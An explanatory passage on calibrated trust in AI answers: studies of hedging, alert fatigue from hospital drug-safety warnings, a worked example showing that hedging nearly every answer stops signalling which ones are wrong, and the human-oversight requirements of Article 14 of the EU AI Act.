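*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in which 11% of users described trusting a chatbot less when the answer mattered more. People in Warren and colleagues' experiment also trusted the medical answer less. But neither finding shows that people get better at spotting which medical answers are wrong. Hedges did seem to help people do that in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

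### Warning fatigue

Hospitals have long experience with software that warns too often. Prescribing systems alert doctors to possible allergies, interactions and wrong doses. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in the review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient, but the habit could carry over to alerts that do matter. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

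The same could happen to hedges. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If it hedges 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, a hedged answer has a 60% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one has a 10% chance, so the hedge is worth noticing. Now suppose a cautious developer makes the AI hedge all 20 wrong answers and 72 of the 80 right ones. A hedged answer then has only a 22% chance of being wrong, barely more than the 20% for answers in general. A hedge on every answer, like a permanent notice under the chat box, doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

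Even with a good warning system, most warnings will be false alarms if errors are rare. One way to limit the damage is to interrupt people only when the warning could change what they do. PRAIM's alert, for example, appears only after a radiologist has called a mammogram clear that the AI rated highly suspicious, so a radiologist who has already decided to recall the woman never sees it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

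Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI used to assess creditworthiness, decide on welfare benefits or assist judges. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override or stop them, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because people ask it about their health.

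These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not require a confidence score, a hedge or any other particular sign of doubt. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with training or a written warning, but the experiment with risk cards suggests that warnings can lower trust without making people any surer of when to rely on AI. The article also mentions only overreliance, not the opposite error, such as a pharmacist rejecting dozens of correctly filled bottles because a display shows uncertainty.
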